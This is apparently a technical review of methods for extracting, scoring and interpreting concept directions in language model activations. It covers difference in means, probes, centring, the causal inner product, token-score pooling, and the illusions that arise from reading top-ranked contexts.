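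The samples in the table drew the two poles independently, but keeping each story with its counterpart reduces the error. When Scherbakov and colleagues did this, directions from separate sets of 250 pairs agreed at 0.988 to 0.990, and directions from sets of 500 agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. Both results correspond to a k of 2.5 to 3 in the formula, so one matched pair reduces the error about as much as four unmatched pairs.

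Some concepts' directions settle much faster than others. Pairs about leadership styles were among the fastest, and pairs about classical moral dilemmas were among the slowest. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were in the slowest 5% in every model. Directions settled more slowly when the two poles' stories used more similar words, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in each model. The directions that settle fastest are therefore often the ones that differences in vocabulary could most easily explain.

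A direction can reflect the writing habits of whoever wrote the texts, even when adding more texts would barely change it. Directions made from one generator's stories classified the other generator's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. But the two generators' directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.87. Each direction came from 500 stories per pole, and at that size random error alone would leave the cosine above 0.99, so most of the gap must come from consistent differences in how the two generators write.

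Van der Ben and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind with nine stories per emotion. They had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories, then extracted emotion vectors from both models on both sets. The main axis of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of pleasantness on both sets, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. The second axis was supposed to match ratings of arousal (how intense or agitated an emotion is). Its correlation peaked at 0.41 and 0.45 on the Gemma stories, but at no more than 0.21 on the Apertus stories. Both models showed this difference, so the stories are a more likely cause than the model that read them.

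### Letting the model sort the texts

Instead of labelling texts by pole, a researcher can sort them by what the model predicts. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, did this for gender. They started from sentences that ChatGPT had written with gender-coded words, and replaced the explicitly gendered terms with neutral ones in half of the data. They then asked a model which gender each sentence described and supplied the start of its answer, such as "The gender mentioned is". For each prompt x, they computed a disparity score from the probabilities of the next token:

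s(x) = P(female word | x) − P(male word | x)

The female words include "she", "woman" and "girl". Prompts that score above 0.05 form the female set, those that score below −0.05 form the male set, and the rest count as neutral. This method requires someone to choose the words but not to label the sentences.

The method subtracts the average neutral activation from every activation, then takes a weighted average within each set, with s(x) as the weight. Suppose two female prompts have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and their activations differ from the neutral average by (2, 0) and (0, 2). The weighted average is (1.8, 0.2), which is much closer to the prompt with the clearer prediction than the plain average of (1, 1) is. Finally, the method scales the female and male averages to length 1 and subtracts one from the other. Without this scaling, the neutral average would cancel out in the subtraction.

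Cyberey and colleagues correlated new prompts' scores on the direction with their disparity scores. The correlation was higher than with ordinary difference in means in six of eight models and about the same in the other two. It rose from 0.69 to 0.88 in Qwen-7B and from 0.84 to 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The disparity score is a difference between next-word probabilities, so these correlations show that the direction tracks the gendered word the model is about to write. They don't show whether it tracks gender in texts where the model isn't about to write such a word. In a second, more direct test, Cyberey and colleagues gave Qwen-1.8B questions about a named person's job, in which only the name suggested a gender. Feminine names scored toward the female end, masculine names toward the male end, and gender-neutral names closest to zero.

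They also made a direction for race from texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, asking the model for the writer's likely race based on dialect. This direction is meant to respond to wording, and some of the texts were translations of each other, with the same meaning in different dialects. The published version of the study, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), presents this direction as evidence that the method generalises to racial bias.

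### Linear probes and recursive feature machines

The weights w of a linear probe can also serve as a concept direction. Training adjusts them so that sigmoid(w · a), a number between 0 and 1, is as close as possible to the label of each activation a. This gives the direction that best separates the two sets, which can differ from the average difference between them that difference in means computes.

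The difference in means and a trained probe can give quite different directions. In the earlier example, "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1). Suppose the positive texts contain 3 units of "happy", the negative texts contain none, and the amount of "cat" varies widely but equally in both sets. The difference in means is then (3, 3), which is what 3 units of "happy" contribute. A well-trained probe finds a direction close to (0, 1), which detects "happy" more reliably because the amount of "cat" doesn't affect the measurement. But (0, 1) equals (1, 1) − (1, 0), so adding it to an activation adds a unit of "happy" and removes a unit of "cat".

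This would explain a result in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), which compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. The positive examples were responses that worked in the concept, and the negative ones were the model's ordinary responses to other instructions. To score steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

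| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts as well as difference in means did, but steered less than half as well. Sparse autoencoders scored low on detection partly because the researchers chose features by their automatically written labels. When they instead used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' AUROC rose to 0.917. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so a high detection score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method tracks meaning.

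The next month, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, proposed a method for concepts that no single linear score captures. Suppose the positive texts lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and the negative ones at (0, 0). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. Their method, the recursive feature machine, first fits a curved function f that predicts the label from the activation. It then computes the gradient of f at each training example, which is the direction in which a small change raises the prediction fastest. From the n gradients g₁ to gₙ, it builds the matrix

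M = (1/n) (g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ)

The main eigenvector of M is the direction along which the prediction changes most overall. In the example, the gradients point left on one side and right on the other. Opposite gradients contribute equally to M, so they add up instead of canceling, and the method finds (1, 0). The method then refits f with more weight on the directions in M and repeats both steps. The concept direction is the final main eigenvector.

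In this example, though, texts that express the concept can lie at either end of the direction (1, 0), so ranking texts from high to low along it would put half of the positive texts at the bottom. Beaglehole and colleagues avoid this problem for detection by training another predictor on the scores, and this predictor can combine scores from different layers.

The recursive feature machine did not always outperform linear methods. With Llama-3.1-8B and the best single layer, a logistic probe detected invented facts in answers with 92.8% accuracy, against 91.6% for the recursive feature machine. On a more general set of texts, directions learned from those answers reached 82.0% accuracy with the recursive feature machine and 71.0% with the logistic probe.

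Scherbakov and colleagues returned to plain difference in means and focused on matching the texts more closely. They measured steering with a score adapted from Wu and colleagues, and their best settings scored 1.18 to 1.27, far above the 0.239 in the table. The directions alone can't be credited with the higher scores because the tasks were too different. Scherbakov and colleagues used prompts that were already about the theme of each contrast, while steering in Wu and colleagues' test had to bring a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into answers to unrelated instructions.

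### How wording enters the direction

All these methods respond to any consistent difference between the two sets of texts, including vocabulary. For difference in means, the contribution of vocabulary has an exact formula at the embedding layer, before the model has processed anything. Let p(w) be the average share of a positive text's tokens that are the token w, q(w) the same for negative texts, and e(w) the embedding of w. Then

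v₀ = sum over all tokens w of (p(w) − q(w)) e(w)

At this layer, the direction depends only on how often each token occurs. Every later layer adds to the same running vector, so v₀ remains one term of the difference in means at every layer, although later layers can add terms that cancel it.

In Scherbakov and colleagues' English stories, "sorry" occurs in 39 of the 200 about admitting an error and in none of the 200 matched stories about hiding one. Forms of "apologize" occur in 25 of the admitting stories and none of the hiding stories, and "admit" in 76 and 18. A shared setup can't prevent this difference in wording, because people who admit mistakes tend to apologize. A new text could therefore score high on the direction either because someone in it admits a mistake or because someone says sorry for being late.

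Banning the concept's name from the stories leaves most of these cues in place. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) discusses a story from Sofroniew and colleagues about a desperate man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that often appear near it. In new stories written under the same ban, averages of fixed word vectors still separated each emotion from eleven others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

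A stricter design would put the telltale words in both sets. For example, the character who hides the error could apologise for something else. Wu and colleagues similarly included texts in their test data that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. They left such texts out of the training data, so the negative examples did not penalise a direction for relying on the word itself.

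## Scoring and ranking contexts

Once researchers have a direction, they can find out what it responds to by scoring a large collection of ordinary texts, or corpus, and reading those that score highest. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for all 1,036 of their concept pairs. Their procedure had seven steps:

1. Collect the texts. They took 128,000 opening exchanges between users and chatbots from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 128,000 passages of web text from OpenWebText. They kept at most 256 tokens of each passage or conversation turn.
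2. Remove duplicates, texts shorter than eight tokens, and repetitive or non-textual items.
3. Run the model on each text and record the activation of every token.
4. Drop tokens that only mark the format, such as those that open a user's turn.
5. Score each remaining token by the cosine between its activation and the direction.
6. Combine the token scores into one score for the text. They did this at every layer in the middle third of the model and kept the highest result.
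7. Sort the texts. They kept the top 128 for each pole.

If duplicates remain, a passage copied across many websites could fill the top of the list. The choices in steps 5 and 6 matter most, apart from the choice of layer.

### Dot product, cosine and centring

Suppose the direction is (1, 0), contexts A and B have activations (6, 8) and (2, 0.5), and the average activation over the corpus is (4, 6). Centring means subtracting this average from every activation before scoring, which leaves (2, 2) for A and (−2, −5.5) for B.

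| Measure | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 6 | 2 | A |
| Cosine | 0.60 | 0.97 | B |
| Dot product after centring | 2 | −2 | A |
| Cosine after centring | 0.71 | −0.34 | A |

Context A's vector has the larger dot product with the concept direction because it is long, although it points mostly in other directions. Context B's vector is short but points almost exactly along the concept direction, so it has the higher cosine. Relative to the average context, A lies two units toward the positive pole and B lies two units toward the negative pole, so centring ranks A first again.

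Centring never changes a ranking by dot product, because it lowers every score by the same amount (4 in this example). It can change a ranking by cosine because it also changes the lengths of the activations.

This matters because a language model's activations share a large component. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, describe the activations as clustering in a narrow cone, mainly because of a few outlier dimensions that are often linked to word frequency. One plausible reason for this link is that a common word like "the" is more likely than a rare one like "basilica" after almost any text. If the model has no separate term for word frequency, part of every final activation must align with the unembeddings of common words.

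The shared component can shift all the scores on a direction. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) scored sentences from company reports and news on environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics. For one governance direction in Qwen-3-8B, the cosines averaged −0.046 with a standard deviation of 0.007, so practically every sentence scored below zero, including those about governance. The direction still ranked governance sentences above others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86. A negative cosine therefore does not necessarily mean that a text expresses the opposite pole.

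Directions can also share a component. If a researcher contrasts many concepts with the same baseline texts, every resulting direction includes the difference between the concept texts as a group and the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's average activation cancels only what the concept texts have in common with the baseline. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, removed the shared component from directions for 201 mathematical concepts by subtracting the directions' average from each one. Without that step, a text could score high on both "ring" and "metric space" just because it is mathematical.

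Centred scores depend on the corpus used to compute the average. If the average activation were (1, 0) instead of (4, 6), B would have a centred cosine of 0.89 instead of −0.34. The same sentence could therefore score high when the average comes from chat messages and low when it comes from news articles.

### The causal inner product

Cos、ines remain a problem even after centring, because training determines the dot products between activations and unembeddings but not the lengths and angles within either set. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows on image data that coordinate changes can alter cosines and nearest neighbours without altering the network's function. Cosines changed more when the coordinate change stretched the space more unequally.

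A common remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) gives the formula as

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Along a direction with variance 100, whitening divides by 10. Along one with variance 0.01, it multiplies by 10. In an experiment on images of digits in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening enlarged the direction with the least variance about 50 times as much as the one with the most. If a direction with little variance contains mostly noise, whitening magnifies that noise.

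The causal inner product that Park and colleagues proposed is a form of whitening based on the covariance of the unembeddings. It replaces the ordinary dot product of two word-based directions u and v with

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Its purpose is to put causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, at right angles. To see how it works, consider an invented vocabulary of four words:

| | Male | Female |
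|---|---|---|
| English | king (−2, −1) | queen (0, −1) |
| French | roi (0, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

Moving from male to female adds (2, 0), and moving from English to French adds (2, 2). These differences have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, although the two concepts vary independently. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying (2, 2) by the inverse gives (0, 2), whose dot product with (2, 0) is 0, so the two concepts are at right angles after adjusting for the covariance.

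The same inverse converts a direction for reading gender into one for changing it. Multiplying (2, 0) by the inverse gives (2, −2). Adding this to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged, since (2, −2) · (2, 2) = 0.

The method assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This holds in the example because all four combinations are in the vocabulary. If "reine" were missing, perhaps because the model splits it into two tokens, the calculation would give a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0.

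In Xiong's formulation, switching to the causal inner product doesn't change how contexts rank by their dot product with a word-pair direction. If whitening multiplies the unembeddings by Σ^(−1/2), it must multiply the activations by Σ^(1/2) to keep the model's predictions the same, and the two factors cancel in the dot product. Cosines do change, as does any comparison of two directions or two contexts.

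Critics object that the right angles may show little about concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the whitening to emotion words and finds that words for joy scatter around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to score negative. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave similar results, and so did randomly generated unembeddings. Part of the reason is that random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ from zero by only about 0.016. Whitening also contributes by pushing the words' vectors apart.

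The post mainly criticizes a later paper, which predicts that the vector for a category such as "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". The right angle can result from how the vectors are built. Suppose whitening has left three words with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An invented category containing all three has the average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A subcategory containing only the first word differs from this by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the dot product of the two is 0, whatever the words mean. A commenter on the post similarly couldn't see how a plot of invented categories could have looked any different, since the mammal words also help determine the animal vector. If so, the plot is weak evidence both for the theory and against it.

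Gangloff tested the same prediction on broader and narrower mathematical concepts and did not find the right angle. The vectors came from texts about each concept instead of from words, and most of the concepts' names are several tokens long, so the prediction could still hold for categories of single words.

Some evidence also supports whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembeddings learned no coherent features without it. This suggests that the raw geometry of unembeddings is a poor guide to meaning, but it is not evidence that whitening makes separable concepts perpendicular.

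In May 2026, Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal geometry helps convert a concept direction found in one language into the matching direction in another, using 17 models and four language pairs. The standard method rotates one language's space onto the other's. They whitened both spaces first, using either the real covariance or a fake one with the same variances along random directions. The real version beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of the 68 combinations and the fake one in 51.0%, so the specific directions in the causal geometry gave no measurable benefit.

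However, the test may have applied the wrong transformation. The formula multiplies the concept directions by Σ^(−1/2), but they appear to have come from final-layer activations, which would call for Σ^(1/2). The choice could matter a great deal, because Acharya and colleagues also found that directions made from activations lie mostly where the unembeddings vary little, and Σ^(−1/2) magnifies those parts of a direction while Σ^(1/2) shrinks them.

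Ordinary cosines often work reasonably well, even though the training objective doesn't guarantee it. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to make the directions for independent concepts nearly orthogonal in the original coordinates. For ranking contexts, then, centring is a well-motivated correction that takes little computation, while the case for the causal inner product is unsettled.

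### Combining the token scores

A text has one score per token, and a ranking needs one score per text. In the following invented example, each text comes first under a different rule:

| Text | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady theme | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One clear mention | 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Builds toward the end | 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

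The mean token score favours texts that are about the concept throughout and can miss a brief but clear mention. The maximum token score picks up brief mentions but is sensitive to stray high scores, which are more likely in long texts. If token scores were independent random draws from a bell curve, the highest of 10 would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text, but it also reflects the model's prediction of the next token.

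An upper quantile is a compromise. The 95% quantile, for instance, is the score that 95% of a text's tokens fall below, so a single stray token in a long text barely affects it. Scherbakov and colleagues combined four quantiles:

score = q₇₅ + 1.5 q₉₀ + 2 q₉₅ + 2.5 q₉₉

The ranking used upper quantiles of the token scores, such as q₉₉, to find texts with a short, strongly relevant stretch, even when most of the text was about something else. In a passage of 256 tokens, q₉₉ is close to the third-highest score. For the opposite pole, the ranking used the corresponding lower quantiles with the sign reversed.

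The best evidence for concentrating on the highest scores comes from *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025). They used texts and images in which people had labelled where each concept occurs, and tested how well different rules detected whether a concept appeared anywhere in an item. They chose the layer and threshold for each rule and concept using separate validation data. The table gives F1 for linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect. The summary token is a special token whose activation represents the whole item.

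| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Summary token | Asking the model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

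The maximum did best on all six datasets. The last token did about as well as a token chosen at random.

A high maximum could still be informative if most of the tokens in a labelled passage scored high, so Goldberg and colleagues also varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of scores from labelled tokens exceeded the threshold. Lowering it recovered more labelled tokens but also included too many unrelated ones. On OpenSurfaces, even at the best layers, only about 40% of labelled tokens scored higher than 98% of tokens from images without the concept, although most images with the concept contained at least one such token. The pattern held for other models and most kinds of concept direction, but not for sparse autoencoder features, where detection was similar whatever share of the labelled tokens' scores exceeded the threshold.

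Goldberg and colleagues explain this concentration with a model of attention. Suppose part of an attention layer attends to tokens that score high on a concept and writes its output back along the same direction. A token with score s gives each token with score t a weight proportional to exp(s · t), then adds the weighted average of the scores to its own. Take a text of 100 tokens, of which 98 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2. After one step, the scores are about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the two highest levels has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap below them has grown only from 1 to 1.13. With enough steps, the high scores would even out relative to one another, but real models have too few layers for this. When Goldberg and colleagues disabled attention components of this kind, the gap between the highest scores and the rest shrank more than when they disabled random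 ones. The theory doesn't explain where the initial differences between tokens come from.

A token can score at the extreme because of its meaning in context or because it is the concept's own name, and a detection test doesn't distinguish between these. A large corpus can also produce many more false extremes than a labelled test set. In a corpus of 128,000 texts of up to 256 tokens each, 2% of all tokens is up to about 650,000. Some of the highest scores may come from line breaks and other structural tokens.

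The maximum is less suitable for measuring how much of a text concerns a concept. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about an ESG topic, then correlated each paragraph's score with its number of relevant sentences. Across four models and three topics, the rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for probes that used the mean activation. It was 0.61 to 0.89 for probes that used whichever rule had classified single sentences best, usually the last token or the maximum.

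Hazenoot and colleagues found that no rule was always best on single sentences. The last token did best on environmental sentences, despite its poor results in the table above, probably because they followed each sentence with a question such as whether it contained environmental content. The last token therefore came just before the model's answer, and its activation may largely have reflected an upcoming "yes" or "no".

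"Maximum" can also mean two different calculations. Goldberg and colleagues took the highest token score. Hazenoot and colleagues took the highest value of each activation entry across the tokens, then scored the resulting vector. For tokens (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the direction (1, −1), the highest token score is 3. The entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which scores 0 and may not resemble any activation the model produced.

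### Retrieving examples from ordinary text

Scherbakov and colleagues used their rankings to check whether directions made from invented stories also work on natural text. They ran the procedure on three model families, using the instruction-trained version of each model for the chats and the base version for the web text. Each run produced about 265,000 candidates, from 1,036 pairs with two poles each and 128 texts per pole.

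Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged the candidates. In each candidate, the researchers marked the five tokens with the largest cosines, positive or negative, and up to three tokens on either side of each. The judge received the whole text, a description of the two poles and the marked stretches. A candidate passed if at least one stretch marked for the intended pole clearly expressed that pole.

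The judge accepted at least one example for each of the 1,036 pairs in every model, counting whichever corpus gave more examples. Between 920 and 953 pairs, depending on the model, had at least 64 accepted examples. Broad contrasts of style, such as formality versus casualness, had the most, and specialised ones, such as safe memory access versus memory errors in code, had the fewest.

Finding at least one passing example for every pair is a weak test. If each text had only a 4% chance of passing, a set of 128 would still contain at least one pass 99.5% of the time. The overall pass rate is more informative. Across runs, 49.1–54.1% of candidates passed, so the judge rejected about half of the highest-ranked texts.

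Some rejections may result from how the researchers marked the texts. They ranked each pole separately, so shifting all of a concept's cosines by the same amount could not change the ranking. But the marking used the sign and size of the raw cosine. If nearly all cosines for a concept are negative, as with the governance direction in Qwen-3-8B, the five largest in absolute value may all count toward the negative pole. A good example of the positive pole would then be rejected because none of its stretches were marked as positive.

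The test doesn't show whether the direction finds more than a word search would. Scherbakov and colleagues report no such comparison, nor a pass rate for randomly chosen texts. The judge is also instructed to accept a stretch of text if its "wording or meaning" matches the pole, so a text that ranks high on admitting an error because it contains "sorry" could pass for the same reason. A fair comparison would involve training a word-count classifier on the same stories, ranking the same texts with it and sending its top 128 to the same judge.

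A classifier based on word counts can outperform concept vectors. In Hazenoot and colleagues' study, a classifier based on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.894 on governance sentences, while none of the concept vectors exceeded 0.881. The best linear probe reached 0.913.

### Comparing scores across concepts

A ranking for one concept needs only the order of the scores. Asking which of several concepts is strongest in a text also requires scores on a common scale, which raw cosines don't provide. For Qwen-3-8B, Hazenoot and colleagues report these figures for 500 test sentences per topic:

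| Direction | Average cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.0338 | 0.0073 |
| Governance | −0.0457 | 0.0067 |

Suppose a sentence scores 0.030 on the social direction and −0.030 on the governance direction. The raw scores suggest that it is about social issues. Standardising subtracts the average score over a reference set of texts and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation

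The sentence's standardised score is slightly below average for social (−0.5) and unusually high for governance (2.3).

Hazenoot and colleagues standardised scores in this way in the paragraph test, separately for each method and topic, which let them plot a probe's log-odds and a concept vector's cosines on the same scale. For other charts, they rescaled the scores so that the lowest became −1 and the highest 1. Zero on that scale is the midpoint between the scores of the two most extreme texts and doesn't mean zero similarity.

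Standardised scores depend on how common the concept is in the reference set. Suppose every text that contains a concept scores 1 and every other text scores 0. In the ESG data, 40% of the sentences in the social set are about social issues, and 27% of those in the governance set are about governance. A relevant sentence would then have a standardised score of 1.2 for social and 1.6 for governance, even though both directions detect their concepts perfectly.

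Scherbakov and colleagues also standardised scores when they tracked all 1,036 directions in coding agents working on impossible tasks. The reference set was every token the agent produced in the same attempt. These scores can show that the fear direction's score rose as failures accumulated, but not whether it was higher in one attempt than in another, because each direction's scores average zero within every attempt.

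## Reading the top-ranked contexts

To name a direction, someone has to read the top-ranked texts and decide what they have in common. For sparse autoencoder features, researchers usually give this job to a language model. As Liu and Deng (2026) describe in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, researchers show the model the top-scoring texts with the highest-scoring tokens marked and ask for a short description. Liu and Deng object that these descriptions are often broad summaries of whatever occurs together in the texts.

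### Why the top of the list misleads

Whoever made a concept direction already knows which concept its top-ranked contexts should share, which makes it easier to see that concept in them. If the top ten contexts for size include passages about the national debt and a new bridge, the reader can count both as matches because the debt is large and bridges are big.

People also find patterns where there are none. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Two annotators read each set, and a pattern counted only if it covered at least three sentences. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets drawn at random, and both did in 4 of those.

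Another problem is that the corpus may contain few good examples of the concept. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means directions in Qwen3.6-27B for 334 concepts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark. For each direction, they took the eight passages with the highest cosines from a corpus of 10 million tokens. A language model judge then tried to pick the concept from ten descriptions. They repeated the test with passages from a second model, which they had trained to write text that scores high on any given direction.

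| Texts shown to the judge | Concept identified |
|---|---|
| Top passages from the corpus | 61.4% |
| Passages written to score high | 95.8% |
| New texts labelled with the concept | 99.4% |

Guessing would give 10%. The judge nearly always succeeded with the written passages, so most of its failures with the corpus came from the available passages, not from the judge or the direction. In a related test on activations from ordinary text, doubling the corpus raised the best cosine by only about 0.025. The best corpus passages reached a cosine of 0.60, and a single written passage reached 0.80. Closing that gap would take about eight doublings, or 2.5 billion tokens, if that rate held.

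Written passages are less varied than corpus passages, and they led to worse descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. A passage can also score high because it contains the concept's name, so the 95.8% figure doesn't show that the directions track meaning.

The highest scores may also have a different cause from ordinary high scores. Suppose that 10,000 texts about large things average 0.20 on a size direction, 500 texts containing "by and large" average 0.40, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top 128 texts would then score about 0.43 or higher, and probably all of them would contain "by and large". Someone reading those 128 would name the direction after the phrase, although texts about large things are twenty times as common.

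*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that the description of a sparse autoencoder feature largely depends on which pattern happens to fill the top examples. As a remedy, it proposes sampling texts from the whole range of activations and grouping them by the parts of the model that produced the activation.

### One direction, several apparent meanings

The best-known warning about reading top-ranked texts comes from a study of BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. Bolukbasi and colleagues took one 768-entry activation per sentence from BERT's last layer. They ranked 624,712 sentences from four corpora by single entries, each of which is also a direction.

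For entry 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about what a song means. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Each list suggested a clear but different meaning for the entry.

The annotators saw lists like these alongside the random sets, and again didn't know which were which:

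| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a single entry | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per entry. Random directions produced patterns as often as single entries did, so a coherent list of top-ranked contexts is not evidence that a direction is special.

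Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to similar sentences having similar activations. The sentence furthest along a direction tends to have similar sentences near it, and these fill the rest of the list. The four corpora also occupy different regions of the activation space, so the neighbours differ from one corpus to another. Outliers contribute too. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of the entries in the top-ten lists, but the illusion persisted without them.

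Some directions did behave consistently. The researchers split each corpus into five equal groups by score and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In the novels, 27.0% of entry-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

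Later work on other models complicates the comparison between corpora. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model label sparse autoencoder features and another use the labels to tell texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. They then measured how consistently this test separated well-labelled features from badly labelled ones when they changed one part of the procedure. On their scale, 1 means perfect consistency and values near 0 mean almost none.

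| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Sample of texts from the same corpus | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Phrasing of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

In Pythia, drawing a new sample from the same corpus changed the results about as much as switching to a new corpus. In Apertus, the new sample changed them more than the new corpus did. A difference between two corpora may therefore be sampling noise, and detecting a real difference requires a second sample from the same corpus for comparison. These results concern how well the labels worked; the content of the labels stayed much the same by an automatic measure of similarity.

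Agreement between corpora is limited evidence that a direction tracks meaning. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to a particular next token may escape the interpretability illusion, because they should promote that token in any context. The top prompts for the neurons it studied came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large, varied text collection. A direction that tracks the next word could therefore pass a two-corpus test more easily than one that tracks meaning.

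These experiments used single neurons, random directions and sparse autoencoder features. A direction made from contrasting texts is more likely to have a single meaning, but its top-ranked contexts in two corpora can still differ in meaning. Scherbakov and colleagues' totals of accepted examples don't show whether the meanings matched in chats and web text, because the totals include only the better corpus for each pair.

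### Emotion directions on ordinary text

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Adam Hollowell examined what 171 emotion directions pick out in ordinary text. Hollowell made the directions from stories, using Sofroniew and colleagues' method, and read activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers. The test corpus contained 47,274 documents and 25.1 million tokens from four sources, including chatbot conversations and the Pile. The score was the dot product of the activation and the unit-length direction.

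According to Hollowell, the original study warned that a direction might follow incidental details of the texts used to make it. That study illustrated its directions by shading every token above a direction's 90th percentile. Hollowell asked which single token scores highest, and sorted the 171 peak tokens by type:

| Type of peak token | Directions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 36 | 21.1% |
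| Punctuation or symbol | 23 | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 20 | 11.7% |
| Function word | 11 | 6.4% |
| Any other word | 81 | 47.4% |

The first four types have no emotional content and together account for 52.6% of the peaks. This is a minimum, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other 81 words fit their emotions. Across the top 20 passages for every direction (3,420 passages), their share was 48.4%.

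Such peaks are also common for random directions. In a separate comparison, 200 random directions peaked on these token types 66.0% of the time, against 51.5% for the emotion directions. The 51.5% corresponds to 88 of 171 directions, so this comparison probably also used each direction's single highest token, though the count is slightly different. The dot product may partly explain the peaks, since it favours tokens with long activation vectors whatever their direction. The emotion directions peaked on content words more often, but the 14.5-percentage-point gap is less certain than the sample sizes suggest, because many emotion directions share their peaks.

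The numerals come from tags such as "NAME_1", which replace people's names in one source, the chat collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. In a passage like "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the highest score falls on the digit. Hollowell notes that all 36 emotions that peak on such a digit involve how people see or relate to one another, for example gratitude, embarrassment and outrage. Eight of the ten directions in the joy family peak on the same digit in one conversation.

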